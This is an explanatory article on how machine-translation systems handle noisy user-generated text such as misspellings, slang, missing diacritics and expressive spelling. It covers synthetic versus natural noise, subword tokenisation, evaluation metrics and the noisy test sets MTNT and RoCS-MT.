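# Natural and synthetic noise in machine translation: grammatical errors, informal language and non-standard spelling

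## Noisy input and how a translation system reads it

Machine translation is the automatic conversion of text from one language into another. Developers build translation systems mostly from proofread text, but people use them on unedited text such as product reviews, forum posts, support requests and phone messages. Researchers call such online writing *user-generated content*. It contains typos, misspellings, grammatical errors, slang, abbreviations and deliberately non-standard spellings, any of which can lead a system to mistranslate a sentence that a human reader would easily understand.

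*Robustness* is how little translation quality falls when the source text is noisy in this way. Anyone who runs or chooses a translation system for such text needs to know which inputs it translates badly, how badly, and what would help.

### Natural and synthetic noise

*Natural noise* means the errors and non-standard forms that people produce when they write, by accident or by choice. *Synthetic noise* means changes that a program makes to clean text by following a stated rule. Here is one sentence in three versions:

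- Clean: To be honest, I don't know when the train leaves.
- With synthetic noise: To be honest, I don't konw when the tarin leaves.
- As a person might type it in a chat: tbh idk when the train leavs

The rule behind "konw" and "tarin" swaps two neighbouring letters inside a word and leaves its first and last letters in place. It comes from *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017), which applies it to every word of four letters or more. Another rule in the paper replaces a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, which turns "noise" into "noide". In the chat version, only "leavs" looks like the product of such a rule. Swapping letters can't turn "I don't know" into "idk". A program could make that change using a list of abbreviations, but somebody would have to compile the list and keep it current.

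Synthetic noise is popular because it is easy to control. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) swapped, doubled, deleted or replaced characters in anywhere from 10% to 100% of the words in a test set, and they still had the clean sentences and their translations for comparison. Social media posts usually have no clean version, and nobody has labelled their errors. Even simple rules for adding noise can need adapting for non-Latin scripts. For Korean, Peters and Martins first had to split each written syllable into the letters that correspond to single keystrokes.

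Some test data falls between the two definitions. Belinkov and Bisk wanted human errors but had no translated text that contained them. They collected misspellings from sources such as French Wikipedia's edit history and essays by learners of Czech, then put them into transcripts of talks wherever a word had a recorded error. *Hybrid* is the term for this in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey of the field. The misspellings are real but their density is not: between 40% and 51% of the words in the test texts changed, far more than most people get wrong. Belinkov and Bisk themselves call this noise natural, so it is worth checking how a study made its "natural" noise before relying on its numbers. (Both their natural and their synthetic noise badly damaged the translations.)

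### What a model learns from

A translation model learns from *parallel data*, which is a large collection of source sentences paired with their translations. The model is a neural network that produces a translation one unit at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next unit, given the source sentence *x* and the part of the translation that already exists. The probability of a whole translation *y* is the product of these steps:

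p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x)

Training adjusts the network's weights, a small batch of sentence pairs at a time, to make the human translation in each pair more probable. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, used 4.2 million pairs for English to German. This procedure does not teach spelling explicitly. If "konw" never appears in the source sentences, the model gets no direct evidence that it should translate it like "know", and has to rely on the surrounding words and the letters themselves.

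Misspellings such as "konw" are rare in parallel data, because such data exists mainly where somebody had a reason to pay a translator. *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) gives the proceedings of bilingual and multilingual parliaments as the classic source. News agencies also publish some articles in several languages, but most researchers can't afford to buy enough of them. The supply of parallel data has since grown a great deal. OPUS, a public hub for parallel text, has more than 300 language pairs with at least a million sentence pairs each, according to *Democratizing Neural Machine Translation with OPUS-MT* (2022). The training data recommended for the 2025 shared task of WMT, the main annual conference on machine translation, includes European Parliament and United Nations documents, news commentary, talks, subtitles and several large web crawls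 (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, 2025).

The training data is not all official prose, since subtitles are informal and web pages vary. But a text that exists in two languages has usually been handled by someone who cared how it looked, and people rarely commission translations of hasty forum replies. According to Belinkov and Bisk, developers rarely train systems to deal with typing errors and instead hope that the relevant noise will occur in the data.

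### How the model splits words into units

A model does not take in whole words, and most models do not take in single letters either. *Subword tokenisation* splits text into frequent character sequences, and these are the units the model reads. Sennrich and colleagues adapted a compression method called byte-pair encoding for this purpose, and it is still in wide use. It builds its list of units as follows:

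1. Split every word in the training text into characters, and mark where the word ends.
2. Count all pairs of neighbouring symbols.
3. Join the most frequent pair into a new symbol, everywhere it occurs.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of merges (59,500 in one of their experiments).

Frequent words end up as a single symbol, while rare words stay in pieces. To split new text, the program breaks each word into characters and applies the same merges. Sennrich and colleagues illustrate this with a vocabulary of "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The first four merges join "r" to the end-of-word mark, "l" to "o", "lo" to "w", and "e" to the final "r". The word "lower" is not in the vocabulary, but these merges split it into "low" and "er". If someone types "lwoer" instead, "l" and "o" are no longer next to each other, so the program can't form "lo", which it needs to form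 "low". It splits the word into "l", "w", "o" and "er".

The same thing happens with real vocabularies. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, give "development" as an example of a word that is one unit when the spelling is correct:

| What the writer typed | Units the model receives |
|---|---|
| development | development |
| develpoment (two letters swapped) | de + vel + p + oment |
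| develoment (one letter missing) | de + vel + oment |
| develfopment (one letter too many) | dev + elf + op + ment |

A person reads the last word as "development" with a stray "f", but the model receives a sequence with "elf" in the middle. The network converts each unit's entry number into a list of learned values (a vector), and the entry for "development" has no built-in connection to the entries for "dev" or "elf". The problem is worse for common words. According to *BPE-Dropout* (2019), byte-pair encoding always splits a given word in the same way and only splits rare words. A model therefore repeatedly sees a common word as one whole unit in training and gets almost no practice at assembling it from parts.

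In a test described in the survey of misspellings, Benamar and colleagues took 100 misspelt words from each of three French collections and compared their units with those of the correct spellings in two language models. The average similarity was 19% for legal text, 27% for emails and 39% for medical text. Noise also makes the input longer. For one older translation model, Peters and Martins counted 1.25 units per English word on clean text and 2.71 after adding keyboard slips. Even deleting letters increases the number of units.

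A model may still recognize a word that has been split into pieces. Kaplan and colleagues tested this in Llama2-7B, an open language model, by breaking up words that are normally one unit and checking whether the model's internal values at the last piece pointed to the original word. When the spelling was left intact, this worked for more than 80% of words at the best layer of the network. With a typing error, it worked for about 40%. Splitting alone therefore does limited harm, at least in this model, and wrong letters do much more. The experiment measured recognition of single English words, not translation, so it doesn't show how many sentences would be mistranslated.

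Tokenisation also explains only part of the problem. Errors such as "their" for "there", or "he go" for "he goes", still produce ordinary units. An abbreviation such as "tbh" might well be a single unit too, and translating it then depends on whether it appeared often enough in the training data for the model to learn its meaning.

### Three kinds of system

Most of the older evidence on noise comes from *models trained for one language pair*. These models are small and trained from scratch on parallel data. The OPUS-MT models that Peters and Martins tested have between 74 million and 235 million parameters (the adjustable weights of the network). The network has an encoder, which processes the source sentence, and a decoder, which generates the translation.

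*Multilingual translation models* have the same two-part design and also learn from parallel data, but a single model covers many languages. NLLB-200 handles 202, and the version in Peters and Martins's experiments has 3.3 billion parameters. The main attraction is that languages with little parallel data can benefit from data from other languages.

*Large language models* instead start by learning to predict the next unit in enormous amounts of general text. This text needs no accompanying translation, so it can include the casual writing that parallel data mostly lacks. Further training then teaches the model to follow instructions. To get a translation, the user writes a prompt such as "Translate this sentence from German to English", adds the sentence, and the model continues from there. Peters and Martins tested GPT-3.5 and TowerInstruct, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned for translation.

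By 2025 language models had become the usual choice. Kocmi and colleagues report that all but one of the outside submissions to the WMT task used them. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) describes a family of specialised translation models that covers 102 languages and also follows instructions, so the boundaries between the categories are now less sharp. The categories matter here because newer systems are considerably more robust than the small single-pair models, and a figure from 2018 may be a poor guide to a system someone would install today.

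### How researchers score a translation

*BLEU* compares a system's output with a *reference translation*, a human translation of the same source. For each length from one to four words, it calculates the share of the output's word sequences that also occur in the reference. These shares are p₁ to p₄. A sequence counts only as many times as it appears in the reference, so repeating a correct word doesn't help. The score is 100 × B × (p₁p₂p₃p₄)^¼, where B is a penalty that drops below 1 when the output is shorter than the reference. BLEU is quick to compute and easy to inspect, but it doesn't measure meaning. If the reference has "the train leaves at six", then "the train departs at six" loses points.

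*COMET* is a neural network trained to predict human judgements of translation quality from the source, the output and the reference. It can give a good paraphrase a high score, and the scores here are on a scale of 0 to 100. Because the source is one of its inputs, noise in the source could distort the score as well as the translation. Peters and Martins therefore gave COMET the clean source, even when the system had translated the noisy one.

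*Quality estimation* scores a translation from the source and output alone, which is useful for social media text, where references are often missing. COMETKiwi is a widely used neural scorer for this, and researchers now also prompt large language models to grade translations. On WMT's 2026 test of scoring methods, whose results the Tencent team reproduces, the best language-model graders reached an average agreement with human judges of about 0.83, where 1 would be perfect. An older COMET model reached 0.74, a variant of BLEU 0.73, and an older COMETKiwi 0.58. These figures are for general test material, not specifically for noisy text. Automatic scores can also favour particular systems. In 2025 one system came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but did considerably worse when Kocmi and colleagues had people judge it.

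### Noisy input and noisy training data

Researchers also use "noise" to mean bad sentence pairs in the training data. A program that collects parallel text from the web will sometimes match a sentence with the wrong translation, or with something that isn't a translation at all. *JParaCrawl* (2019), which describes a large English–Japanese collection, says the drawback of using the web as a source is that correct pairs are hard to identify. The usual remedy is to filter out bad pairs. The organisers of the 2025 WMT task published COMETKiwi scores for the training pairs so that participants could remove the worst ones.

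Someone who types "tbh idk when the train leavs" means something definite, and a correct translation of it exists. If the system mistranslates the sentence, the failure happens during use, and cleaning the training data will not necessarily prevent it. Cleaning could even make such failures slightly more likely if the filter removes misspelt source sentences that have correct translations. These pairs are useful for training a system to handle noisy input, and some developers add them on purpose.

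## The kinds of natural variation, and why they are hard to specify

Developers need to know what people type before they can test or train a system on noisy input. Several groups of researchers have listed the kinds of variation. *Treebanking User-Generated Content* (Sanguinetti, Cassidy and colleagues, 2020) collects examples in six languages while working out how to annotate the grammar of online text. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2025) derives twelve kinds of variation from instructions to human translators. The kinds overlap, since a single word can be misspelt, lengthened and in capitals at once.

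### Misspellings and missing accents

Typing slips are the most familiar kind. A French writer dropped the last letter of two words and typed "j'arrive pas à boir normalemen" ("I can't drink normally"), which one system translated as "I can't drink normal men." Presumably the system received "men", an English word, as a separate unit. The example comes from *Understanding the Impact of UGC Specificities on Translation Quality* (Rosales Núñez, Seddah and Wisniewski, 2021), where "UGC" means user-generated content.

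Some spelling errors produce another real word. Someone who meant "tous ceux" ("all those") typed "toux ceux", and because "toux" is French for "cough", an older system in the same study began its translation "I suggest cough those who have minds". *RoCS-MT* (Bawden and Sagot, 2023) includes the Reddit comment "HOW DARE YOU SWEAR IN FRONT OF MY SUN". A spelling checker that only looks words up in a dictionary won't catch "toux" or "sun". Phone autocorrection also introduces errors. Sanguinetti and colleagues cite a case where it changed the Irish word "coicíse" ("fortnight") to the English "concise".

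Phonetic spellings follow the sound of a word, and people often use them on purpose. One French writer typed "c normal kon est jms parler d'elle" for "c'est normal qu'on a jamais parlé d'elle" ("it's normal no one ever spoke about her"). "Kon" merges "qu'on" into one word with the same sound, and "est" ("is") stands where standard French has "a" ("has"). Digits can also stand for sounds, as in the German "k1 Mensch" for "kein Mensch" ("nobody"), where "1" is read as "ein" ("one"). If a system copies that digit, the translation contains a number the writer never mentioned.

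Many people leave out accents and other diacritics to save effort. The Turkish for "trees in Istanbul", "İstanbul'daki ağaçlar", becomes "Istanbuldaki agaclar", which also loses its apostrophe. Omitting diacritics can make translation much worse in a language that uses many of them. Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, found that a Czech–English system lost about 10 BLEU points when the input had none. In Arabic, writers often omit the marks even in careful text, so a system has to infer them from context. Al Sharou, Li and Specia (2021), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Noise in Natural Language Processing*, give the example of a word that means "grandfather" with a mark above its first letter and "diligence" with the mark below it.

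Grammatical errors, such as a wrong preposition or verb ending, are another kind of natural variation. They rarely produce unfamiliar words, but they can change what a sentence says about who did what, or when.

### Abbreviations, slang and expressive spelling

Informal abbreviations and acronyms include "idk", the German "zuggm" for "zugegebenermaßen" ("admittedly") and the French "mdr", which people use like "lol". Whether a system translates them correctly depends largely on how common the form is. Bawden and Sagot found that several systems could translate "tho" ("though"), but "tmro" ("tomorrow") was harder. When systems fail, they often copy the word into the translation or leave it out. Leaving it out is arguably worse, because a reader who doesn't know the source language can't see that anything is missing.

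Slang does not always involve unusual spelling. French *verlan* reverses syllables, so "louche" ("shady") becomes "chelou". In Cockney rhyming slang, "loaf" means "head" because "head" rhymes with "loaf of bread", and a literal translation would refer to bread. Online platforms also have their own vocabulary, such as "OP" for the person who started a discussion.

People lengthen words for emphasis, as in a sentence from Bawden and Sagot's collection about how politics used to be "moooorrreeee poollliitte". Of the eleven systems whose German output they show, all but GPT-4 copied "moooorrreeee" more or less unchanged. Two of the outputs also left some ordinary words nearby in English, so one odd word can also harm the translation of the words around it.

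People read capitals easily, but "VOIR" and "voir" are different character sequences and are usually split into different units. Rosales Núñez and colleagues describe a French sentence in capitals that meant "I just watched Jean and Jean, can't take it", with "Jean" replacing the real names. The older system translated it as "I'm going to kill Jean and Jean I can't believe it."

Missing punctuation can cause errors before translation starts, because many systems translate one sentence at a time and the text must first be split into sentences. Bawden and Sagot divided their Reddit posts into 1,922 sentences by hand. A standard program found only 1,660 in the raw text, so it must often have run sentences together. After they corrected the text, the program found 1,996.

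Emojis and hashtags often sit outside the sentence, where a system can copy them unchanged, but some are part of the grammar. In "Je t'<3", the heart replaces the verb of "Je t'aime" ("I love you"). Nishimwe and colleagues cite a French post that begins "#CaMeVénèreQuand" ("#ItAnnoysMeWhen") and continues with what annoys the writer. A system that copies this hashtag into an English translation leaves the first half of the sentence in French.

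Writers also disguise swear words and other sensitive words, as in the Italian "caxxo" for "cazzo" or the English "ki11" for "kill". Sometimes the platform masks the word automatically. In both cases, the translation system has to recover the original word from its disguised form.

### Mixed languages, second scripts and dialects

Online writers mix languages within a sentence and even within a word. Sanguinetti and colleagues quote the Italian "non fare la bad girl" ("don't be a bad girl"), and Al Sharou and colleagues give "努力ing", which adds an English ending to a Chinese word for working hard. Borrowed words can be harder to spot when a writer respells them. One Irish speaker wrote "áicbheaird", which looks Irish but imitates the sound of the English "awkward".

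Arabic speakers often type their language in Latin letters, using digits for sounds that the Latin alphabet lacks. "Taḥrīr" ("liberty") becomes "ta7rīr", where the 7 stands for the Arabic letter ح. A model trained on Arabic only in Arabic script cannot apply what it learned about the word to this spelling. The spelling also varies from writer to writer, just as the name Mohammed has several spellings in English. Sanguinetti and colleagues describe a collection that combines several of these difficulties, with newspaper-forum comments that mix French with North African dialects of Arabic written in Latin letters.

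When a dialect has no standard spelling, it isn't clear what a text deviates from. Each writer may spell a word by ear, and two spellings can be equally good. According to *Variation is the Norm* (2026), *normalisation* (rewriting text in standard spelling and grammar) assumes a default norm, which many dialects lack. Programs usually use the standard language as the norm instead, but then they are partly translating the dialect, not just correcting it.

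A standard word can look like the obvious match for a non-standard spelling and still be the wrong one. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016) reports spellings that are highly specific to African-American English online, including "dwn", "kmsl" and "thoe", which comes from "though". In "Girl Madison outfit THOE", the word comments on the outfit and does not introduce a contrast as "though" would. Changing it to "though" makes the sentence look more standard but removes a clue to its meaning.

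### Which kinds do the most damage

Rosales Núñez and colleagues tried to measure the effect of each kind of variation separately. They took 400 French social media sentences that already had English translations. One of the researchers marked every departure from standard French, assigned it to one of thirteen types (adapted from Sanguinetti and colleagues) and wrote a more standard version of it. This gave more than 1,310 annotations, roughly three per sentence. The team also adjusted the English translations to match the corrected French.

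Each annotation had its own correction, so they could correct all but one in a sentence and see the effect of the remaining one. A sentence with three annotations yields three test sentences. In total they had 1,306 sentences, each with a single departure from the standard.

They tested three models trained only on ordinary parallel data: an older recurrent network, a model that processes text one character at a time, and a Transformer, the design behind most current systems. The table gives the BLEU score on the noisy sentences divided by the score on their corrected versions. A value of 0.75 means the noise lowered the model's score by a quarter.

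| Type of variation | Recurrent | Character-based | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emojis | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Interjections (such as "mdr") | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Lengthened words, repeated punctuation | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Inconsistent capitals | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Hashtags, @-mentions, web addresses | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Contractions (such as "jms") | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Wrong gender or number | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
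| Missing or added letters | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Wrongly split or joined words | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Names | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Missing diacritics | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| Wrong verb tense | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Phonetic spelling | 0.93 | 0.86 | 1.03 |

The Transformer handled ordinary errors well. Its translation quality dropped most on expressive features, which letter-swapping rules don't imitate. The recurrent network had the most trouble with capitals and the character-based model with hashtags and similar items, so the order of difficulty depends on the model.

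The exact ranking is uncertain because some of the test sets had only about 40 sentences and the order depends on the score used. With chrF, which compares short character sequences instead of words, the Transformer's worst type was capitals (0.80), and emojis rose to 0.88. The correction process gave misspelt words a standard spelling, but it could remove an emoji or "mdr" from both the French and the English. Part of the loss on emojis therefore probably reflects a failure to reproduce the symbol rather than a misunderstanding of the sentence. Values above 1 don't mean that noise helps, because the corrections may have introduced slight oddities and different scores differ by about that much.

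When every annotated departure was left uncorrected, the Transformer scored 28.6 BLEU, against 33.6 on the corrected sentences. The loss grew with the number of departures per sentence. The ratio of the uncorrected score to the corrected one was 0.96 with one departure, 0.89 with two, 0.86 with three and 0.84 with four or more. Rosales Núñez and colleagues call this decline linear and infer that the types of departure act independently. That inference seems too strong, because the decline appears to slow as departures increase.

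The character-based model's result of 0.99 on missing or added letters seems to conflict with Belinkov and Bisk's finding that misspellings badly hurt the performance of such models. Much of the difference may be due to the amount of noise, since each sentence here had only one problem, while Belinkov and Bisk sometimes changed half the words or more.

Later results are less reassuring about phonetic spelling. Bawden and Sagot scored systems from the 2023 WMT conference on English Reddit text and found that the weaker ones struggled most with phonetic spellings, contractions, missing vowels, truncated words and misspellings. One commercial system averaged 64 COMET on English–German sentences with phonetic spellings and 76 on sentences with unusual punctuation, though Bawden and Sagot warn against comparing types directly because the sentences differ. Still, it would be unwise to conclude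 from the 1.03 in the table that phonetic spelling is harmless, because some examples in their collection, such as "HEERE'Z A QWESHCHUN FER YA", are much further from the standard than the French "c" for "c'est".

### What a specification would have to contain

A practitioner might hope to turn such a list into a program that produces realistic noise. In mathematical terms, a synthetic rule is a known probability q(x′ | x), the chance that the program turns a clean sentence x into a noisy version x′. Take the rule that swaps two neighbouring letters inside a word. If it chooses evenly, "train" becomes "tarin" half the time and "trian" the other half, and the probability of "trane" is zero. For a single clean sentence, the average damage is

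L(q) = Σ q(x′ | x) × d(x, x′)

where the sum runs over all noisy versions and d is the fall in translation quality. Anyone can estimate L(q) as precisely as they like by running the program more often. But users do not follow q. They follow some other distribution, p(x′ | x, writer, keyboard, language, community, date), and nobody can write that one down. L(q) is a good guide to L(p) in two cases: the program produces the harmful forms about as often as people do, or the particular form hardly matters.

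Some kinds of natural variation are easy to approximate. In Bawden and Sagot's collection, 137 words with missing vowels took only 33 different forms, and a list could cover most of those. The 345 spelling errors, however, took 306 different forms, so a list made from one sample would miss most of the errors in the next. Rules that alter letters can produce endless new misspellings, but not necessarily the ones people make, as Belinkov and Bisk also noticed when they went through a sample of German errors by hand. In *MTNT*, Michel and Neubig make the broader point that scrambling letters or replacing single words doesn't cover all the variation in internet language.

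The amount of noise also varies with the writer. In the Czech collections that Náplava and colleagues used, annotators had changed 5.8% of the words in native-speaking students' essays, 15.6% in web discussions and 22.1% in essays by second-language learners. For English the range was 4.7% to 11.7%. Michel and Neubig ran spelling checkers over their Reddit test set and found 2.18 errors per 100 words, against 0.21 in a standard news test. These spelling-checker counts leave out punctuation and most other things annotators correct. A developer who picks a noise level without looking at the users' text could easily be wrong by a factor of four.

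Non-standard spelling also varies between communities and over time. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (2017) examines an online community that altered the spelling of its hashtags, and follows how members' use of the variants changed during their time there. A list of forms collected from one forum or year may be incomplete for the next.

Estimating p(x′ | x) also requires pairs of noisy and clean sentences, and social media posts usually lack the clean version. An annotator can guess it but, as Sanguinetti and colleagues point out, can't tell from the text alone whether a form was intentional. For "thoe", or for a dialect without a standard spelling, there may be no suitable x. The probability is then undefined, at least until somebody decides what counts as the clean version.

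Errors also cluster. Suppose that 5% of all words are noisy. If the errors were independent, about one ten-word sentence in a thousand would contain four or more of them. If the noise instead all fell in one tenth of the sentences, with half the words in those sentences noisy on average, the overall rate would still be 5%, but about eighty sentences in a thousand would have four or more errors. When quality falls roughly in proportion to the number of errors, the average score is nearly the same in both cases, but with clustered errors a few users get terrible translations while most notice nothing.

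Writers use many of these forms for a reason. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) notes that linguists have documented how spelling carries social meaning, while language technology researchers have often treated spelling variation as a problem to fix. Al Sharou and colleagues separate "harmful noise" from "useful noise" such as lengthened words or repeated punctuation, which can express emphasis or annoyance. Where such forms appear depends on what the writer wants to convey. A program that lengthens random words could produce "I want to gooo to the bank" as readily as "I'm sooo tired", so it would put the emphasis in odd places even if its overall rate were correct.

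Finally, natural noise usually comes with *domain mismatch*, a difference in topic, vocabulary and style from the training text. Rosales Núñez and colleagues trained a Transformer on subtitles. It scored 31.4 BLEU on other subtitles, 27.5 on French social media posts and 26.7 on edited news. The score fell about as much on the noisy posts as on the news, so one might conclude that noise adds nothing to the effect of an ordinary change of domain.

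They argue that this would be a mistake, because BLEU overstates how well systems translate social media text. Names, links and emojis are often identical in both languages, so a system can raise its score by copying them. The untranslated French posts scored 15.1 against the English references, compared with 2.7 for the untranslated news text. Comparing scores on the same sentences before and after correction is a fairer test, and the difference there was 5 points. Noise doesn't account for all of that difference, because the corrections also replaced unfamiliar names with "Jean". Synthetic tests avoid this problem because the topic and vocabulary are the same before and after the change.

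### Sampling errors from corrections

One reply is that nobody needs to write p down if they can sample from it. Wikipedia's edit history contains millions of corrections, and language teachers have marked many thousands of learners' sentences. Each correction supplies both halves of the missing pair. Náplava and colleagues built a program on this principle, using corrected texts in English, Czech, German and Russian. It works as follows:

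1. Count how often annotators corrected each kind of error, such as diacritics, capitals, spelling, word endings, punctuation, spacing and word order.
2. Turn the counts into probabilities, with a separate set (a "profile") for each group of writers.
3. For each clean sentence, draw an error rate from the spread of rates in the corrected texts.
4. Add errors at that rate.

This answers several of the objections above. The misspellings follow patterns that people produce, the rates differ between students and web users, and the third step reproduces some of the clustering because it gives some sentences a high rate and others almost none.

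Náplava and colleagues found that, at the same percentage of changed words, a Czech–English system lost about as much translation quality with native speakers' errors as with second-language learners' errors, although the mix of errors differed. They conclude that the number of errors in a text matters much more than their types. If so, a developer mainly needs the right error rate, which is much easier to estimate than p.

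They also tested their method on 2,223 Czech sentences that people had typed into a translation website. The ordinary system scored 43.3 BLEU on the raw sentences and 50.9 on manually corrected versions. A system trained with sampled errors scored 47.0 on the raw sentences, closing about half of the gap. It's hard to say how much of the remaining gap comes from forms that the sampling missed, since some errors destroy information that no training could recover.

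But corrections record only what somebody considered wrong and fixed. Most of the marked texts are essays, and few students write "mdr" or hearts in an essay. Corrections by encyclopaedia editors cover a similarly narrow range of writing. The conclusion that the mix of error types doesn't matter is based only on profiles of corrected errors. In the table above, the Transformer's largest losses came from emojis, interjections and lengthening, and Náplava and colleagues' program has no dedicated category for any of these.

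There is little data even for plain errors. Of the four languages, only Czech had a collection of web discussions, with 11,608 sentences. German and Russian had texts by learners and heritage speakers, and the native English part had 988 sentences. Dialects without a standard spelling are the hardest case, because there is no agreed form to correct them to.

Sampling from corrections therefore models mistakes much better than letter swapping does, but it models informal style poorly. To get examples of informal style, researchers have to collect real messages and work out by hand what each one means in standard language. Rosales Núñez and colleagues spent 200 hours on their 400 sentences, or half an hour per sentence.

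## Choosing or building a test set of naturally noisy text

Making a test set takes half an hour per sentence, so most developers will want to check whether an existing one would do before they make their own. The available sets differ a lot in how their makers searched for noise, and few include a clean version of each sentence.

### MTNT

Michel and Neubig published MTNT ("Machine Translation of Noisy Text") in 2018, when tests of robustness still relied mostly on synthetic noise. It consists of comments from Reddit. The English comments have French and Japanese translations, and the French and Japanese comments have English ones.

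Plenty of Reddit comments are in fairly standard language, so Michel and Neubig needed an automatic way to find the others. They compared comments with clean text of the kind that developers train translation systems on, such as 5.85 million sentences for English. The procedure was as follows:

1. Discard comments that contain a web address, come from a bot or appear to be in another language.
2. For English and French, keep only comments with at least one word that never occurs in the clean text.
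3. Score each line with a language model trained on the clean text. Keep the comment if any line scores below 99% of the clean sentences.
4. Drop the extremes of what remains. Some comments are too strange to be useful, such as pictures made of keyboard characters, and others aren't noisy enough.
5. Pick 15,000 comments per language at random and send them to a translation company, along with the title of the discussion.

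The language model in step 3 is a simple one that predicts each subword unit from the four before it. The score of a line with units w₁ … wₙ is the average log probability:

s = (1/n) × Σ log P(wᵢ | wᵢ₋₄ … wᵢ₋₁)

Because this is an average, one misspelling in a long line hardly changes it. Short lines full of unusual forms pass the filter most easily.

The translations varied in quality. Michel and Neubig split the test comments into sentences by hand and removed poor translations, which left about 1,000 sentence pairs in each of the four directions. Most of the rest became training data, which they checked less closely. It has 36,058 pairs from English to French, 19,161 from French to English, and about 6,000 in each direction for Japanese. This training data is useful for *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific dataset.

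The test set is less noisy than its name suggests. The rate of 2.18 misspellings per 100 English words, mentioned earlier, comes from the English–French part and amounts to about 350 misspellings in 1,020 sentences, so at least about two thirds of the sentences must contain none. Grammatical errors are rarer, at 0.56 per 100 words. The French text has a higher misspelling rate, 4.6 per 100 words, but it was checked with Microsoft Word, which seems to have counted names as errors.

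MTNT is difficult for other reasons too. *Naver Labs Europe's Systems for the WMT19 Machine Translation Robustness Task* (2019) lists the names of celebrities and politicians, English words in Japanese comments, Reddit jargon such as "upvote", and characters that Reddit uses for formatting. Michel and Neubig's English–French model scored 21.8 BLEU on MTNT and 33.5 on news, but without a clean version of the comments, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from noise. MTNT is still a reasonable choice for comparing systems on French or Japanese forum text, or for comparing a new system with published results. The organisers of the 2019 and 2020 shared tasks on robustness collected further Reddit test sets.

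### RoCS-MT

Bawden and Sagot wanted a harder test set because they thought MTNT's method finds only a limited amount of non-standard language. Their set, RoCS-MT (2023), contains 1,922 English sentences from 391 Reddit posts, with translations into French, German, Czech, Ukrainian and Russian.

Bawden and Sagot started with about 80 search terms, such as "ppl", "gr8", "alot" and "definately", and looked for posts from 2017 to 2022 that contained them. They then used a program trained on hand-labelled tweets to remove posts that looked standard. They chose the final passages by hand and included sentences without any of the search terms, which reduces the influence of the list.

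Bawden, a native English speaker, then wrote a normalised version of every sentence, asking people who knew the topic (video games, for instance) when a post was unclear. The aim was text that a person might naturally write in standard English, so "btw" becomes "by the way", but "lol" stays because hardly anyone writes "laughing out loud". Labels record the kind of change each word needed, such as those for an acronym, a contraction and missing vowels in "btw I wud prefer them rlly quick".

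Professional translators worked from the normalised sentences but could also see the noisy originals, the rest of the post and notes on slang and context. Bawden and Sagot asked them to write standard language and not to use machine translation, which could have made the references resemble the output of particular systems.

The labels also show which questions the set can answer:

| Type of change | Sentences containing it |
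|---|---|
| Punctuation | 1,259 |
| Capitals | 1,059 |
| Acronyms | 277 |
| Phonetic spelling | 268 |
| Spelling errors | 261 |
| Missing vowels | 122 |
| Lengthened words | 117 |
| Grammar | 73 |
| Emoticons | 10 |

The set has enough examples to study abbreviations and misspellings. It has 73 sentences with grammatical errors, plus a few dozen with wrong word endings or missing articles, so anyone mainly interested in grammatical errors would need another source. It also leaves out posts that mix languages.

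In 2025 Bawden and Sagot released a second version with corrected references, more alternative references and newly annotated spans. The alternatives matter because English often doesn't reveal a speaker's gender, while translations into some other languages have to. The first version had a second reference for such sentences only in Ukrainian, so in the other languages a system could lose points for a correct translation if it chose a different gender from the translator. New tests should use the second version, and scores on the two versions aren't comparable.

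### Why each item should have a clean version

An ideal test item combines a noisy source sentence, a clean version of it and a translation. Peters and Martins wrote in 2024 that they knew of no corpus with all three, although RoCS-MT had appeared the year before. The corrected French and Czech sentences described in the previous section also have this structure.

Suppose the noisy source is x′, the clean source is x and the reference translation is y. A tester runs both sources through the system T and scores both outputs against the same reference:

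d = s(T(x), y) − s(T(x′), y)

Here, s is a quality score such as COMET, and d is the loss due to the noise. The topic, names and intended meaning are the same in both runs, so their effects on the score largely cancel out.

Take the RoCS-MT sentence about politics from the previous section. The noisy source is "politics used to be moooorrreeee poollliitte we neeeeed a return to The Discouuurrrse", and the clean source is "politics used to be more polite. We need a return to the discourse". The German reference ends in "eine Rückkehr zum Diskurs" ("a return to the discourse"). Three of the 2023 systems translated the two versions like this:

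| System | From the clean source | From the noisy source |
|---|---|---|
| ONLINE-W, an anonymised online system | die Politik früher höflicher war. Wir brauchen eine Rückkehr zum Diskurs | Politik früher moooorrreeee poollliitte we neeeeed a return to The Discouuurrrse |
| A system based on NLLB-200 | Politik früher höflicher war | Politik war früher moooorrreeeeeee poollliitte, wir brauchen eine Rückkehr zu The Discouuurrrse |
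| GPT-4 | die Politik früher höflicher war. Wir brauchen eine Rückkehr zur Diskussion | die Politik früher viiiieeeel höflicher war, wir brauchen eine Rückkehr zur Diskussion |

ONLINE-W translated the clean version correctly and left most of the noisy one in English, so the noise caused the failure. The NLLB system dropped the whole second sentence of the clean version but translated most of it in the noisy version, so it evidently has a problem with omissions that correcting the spelling would not fix. GPT-4 wrote "Diskussion" where the reference has "Diskurs" in both versions, so any points it lost for that word have nothing to do with noise. A tester with only the noisy source and the reference would probably have blamed the noise for all of these differences.

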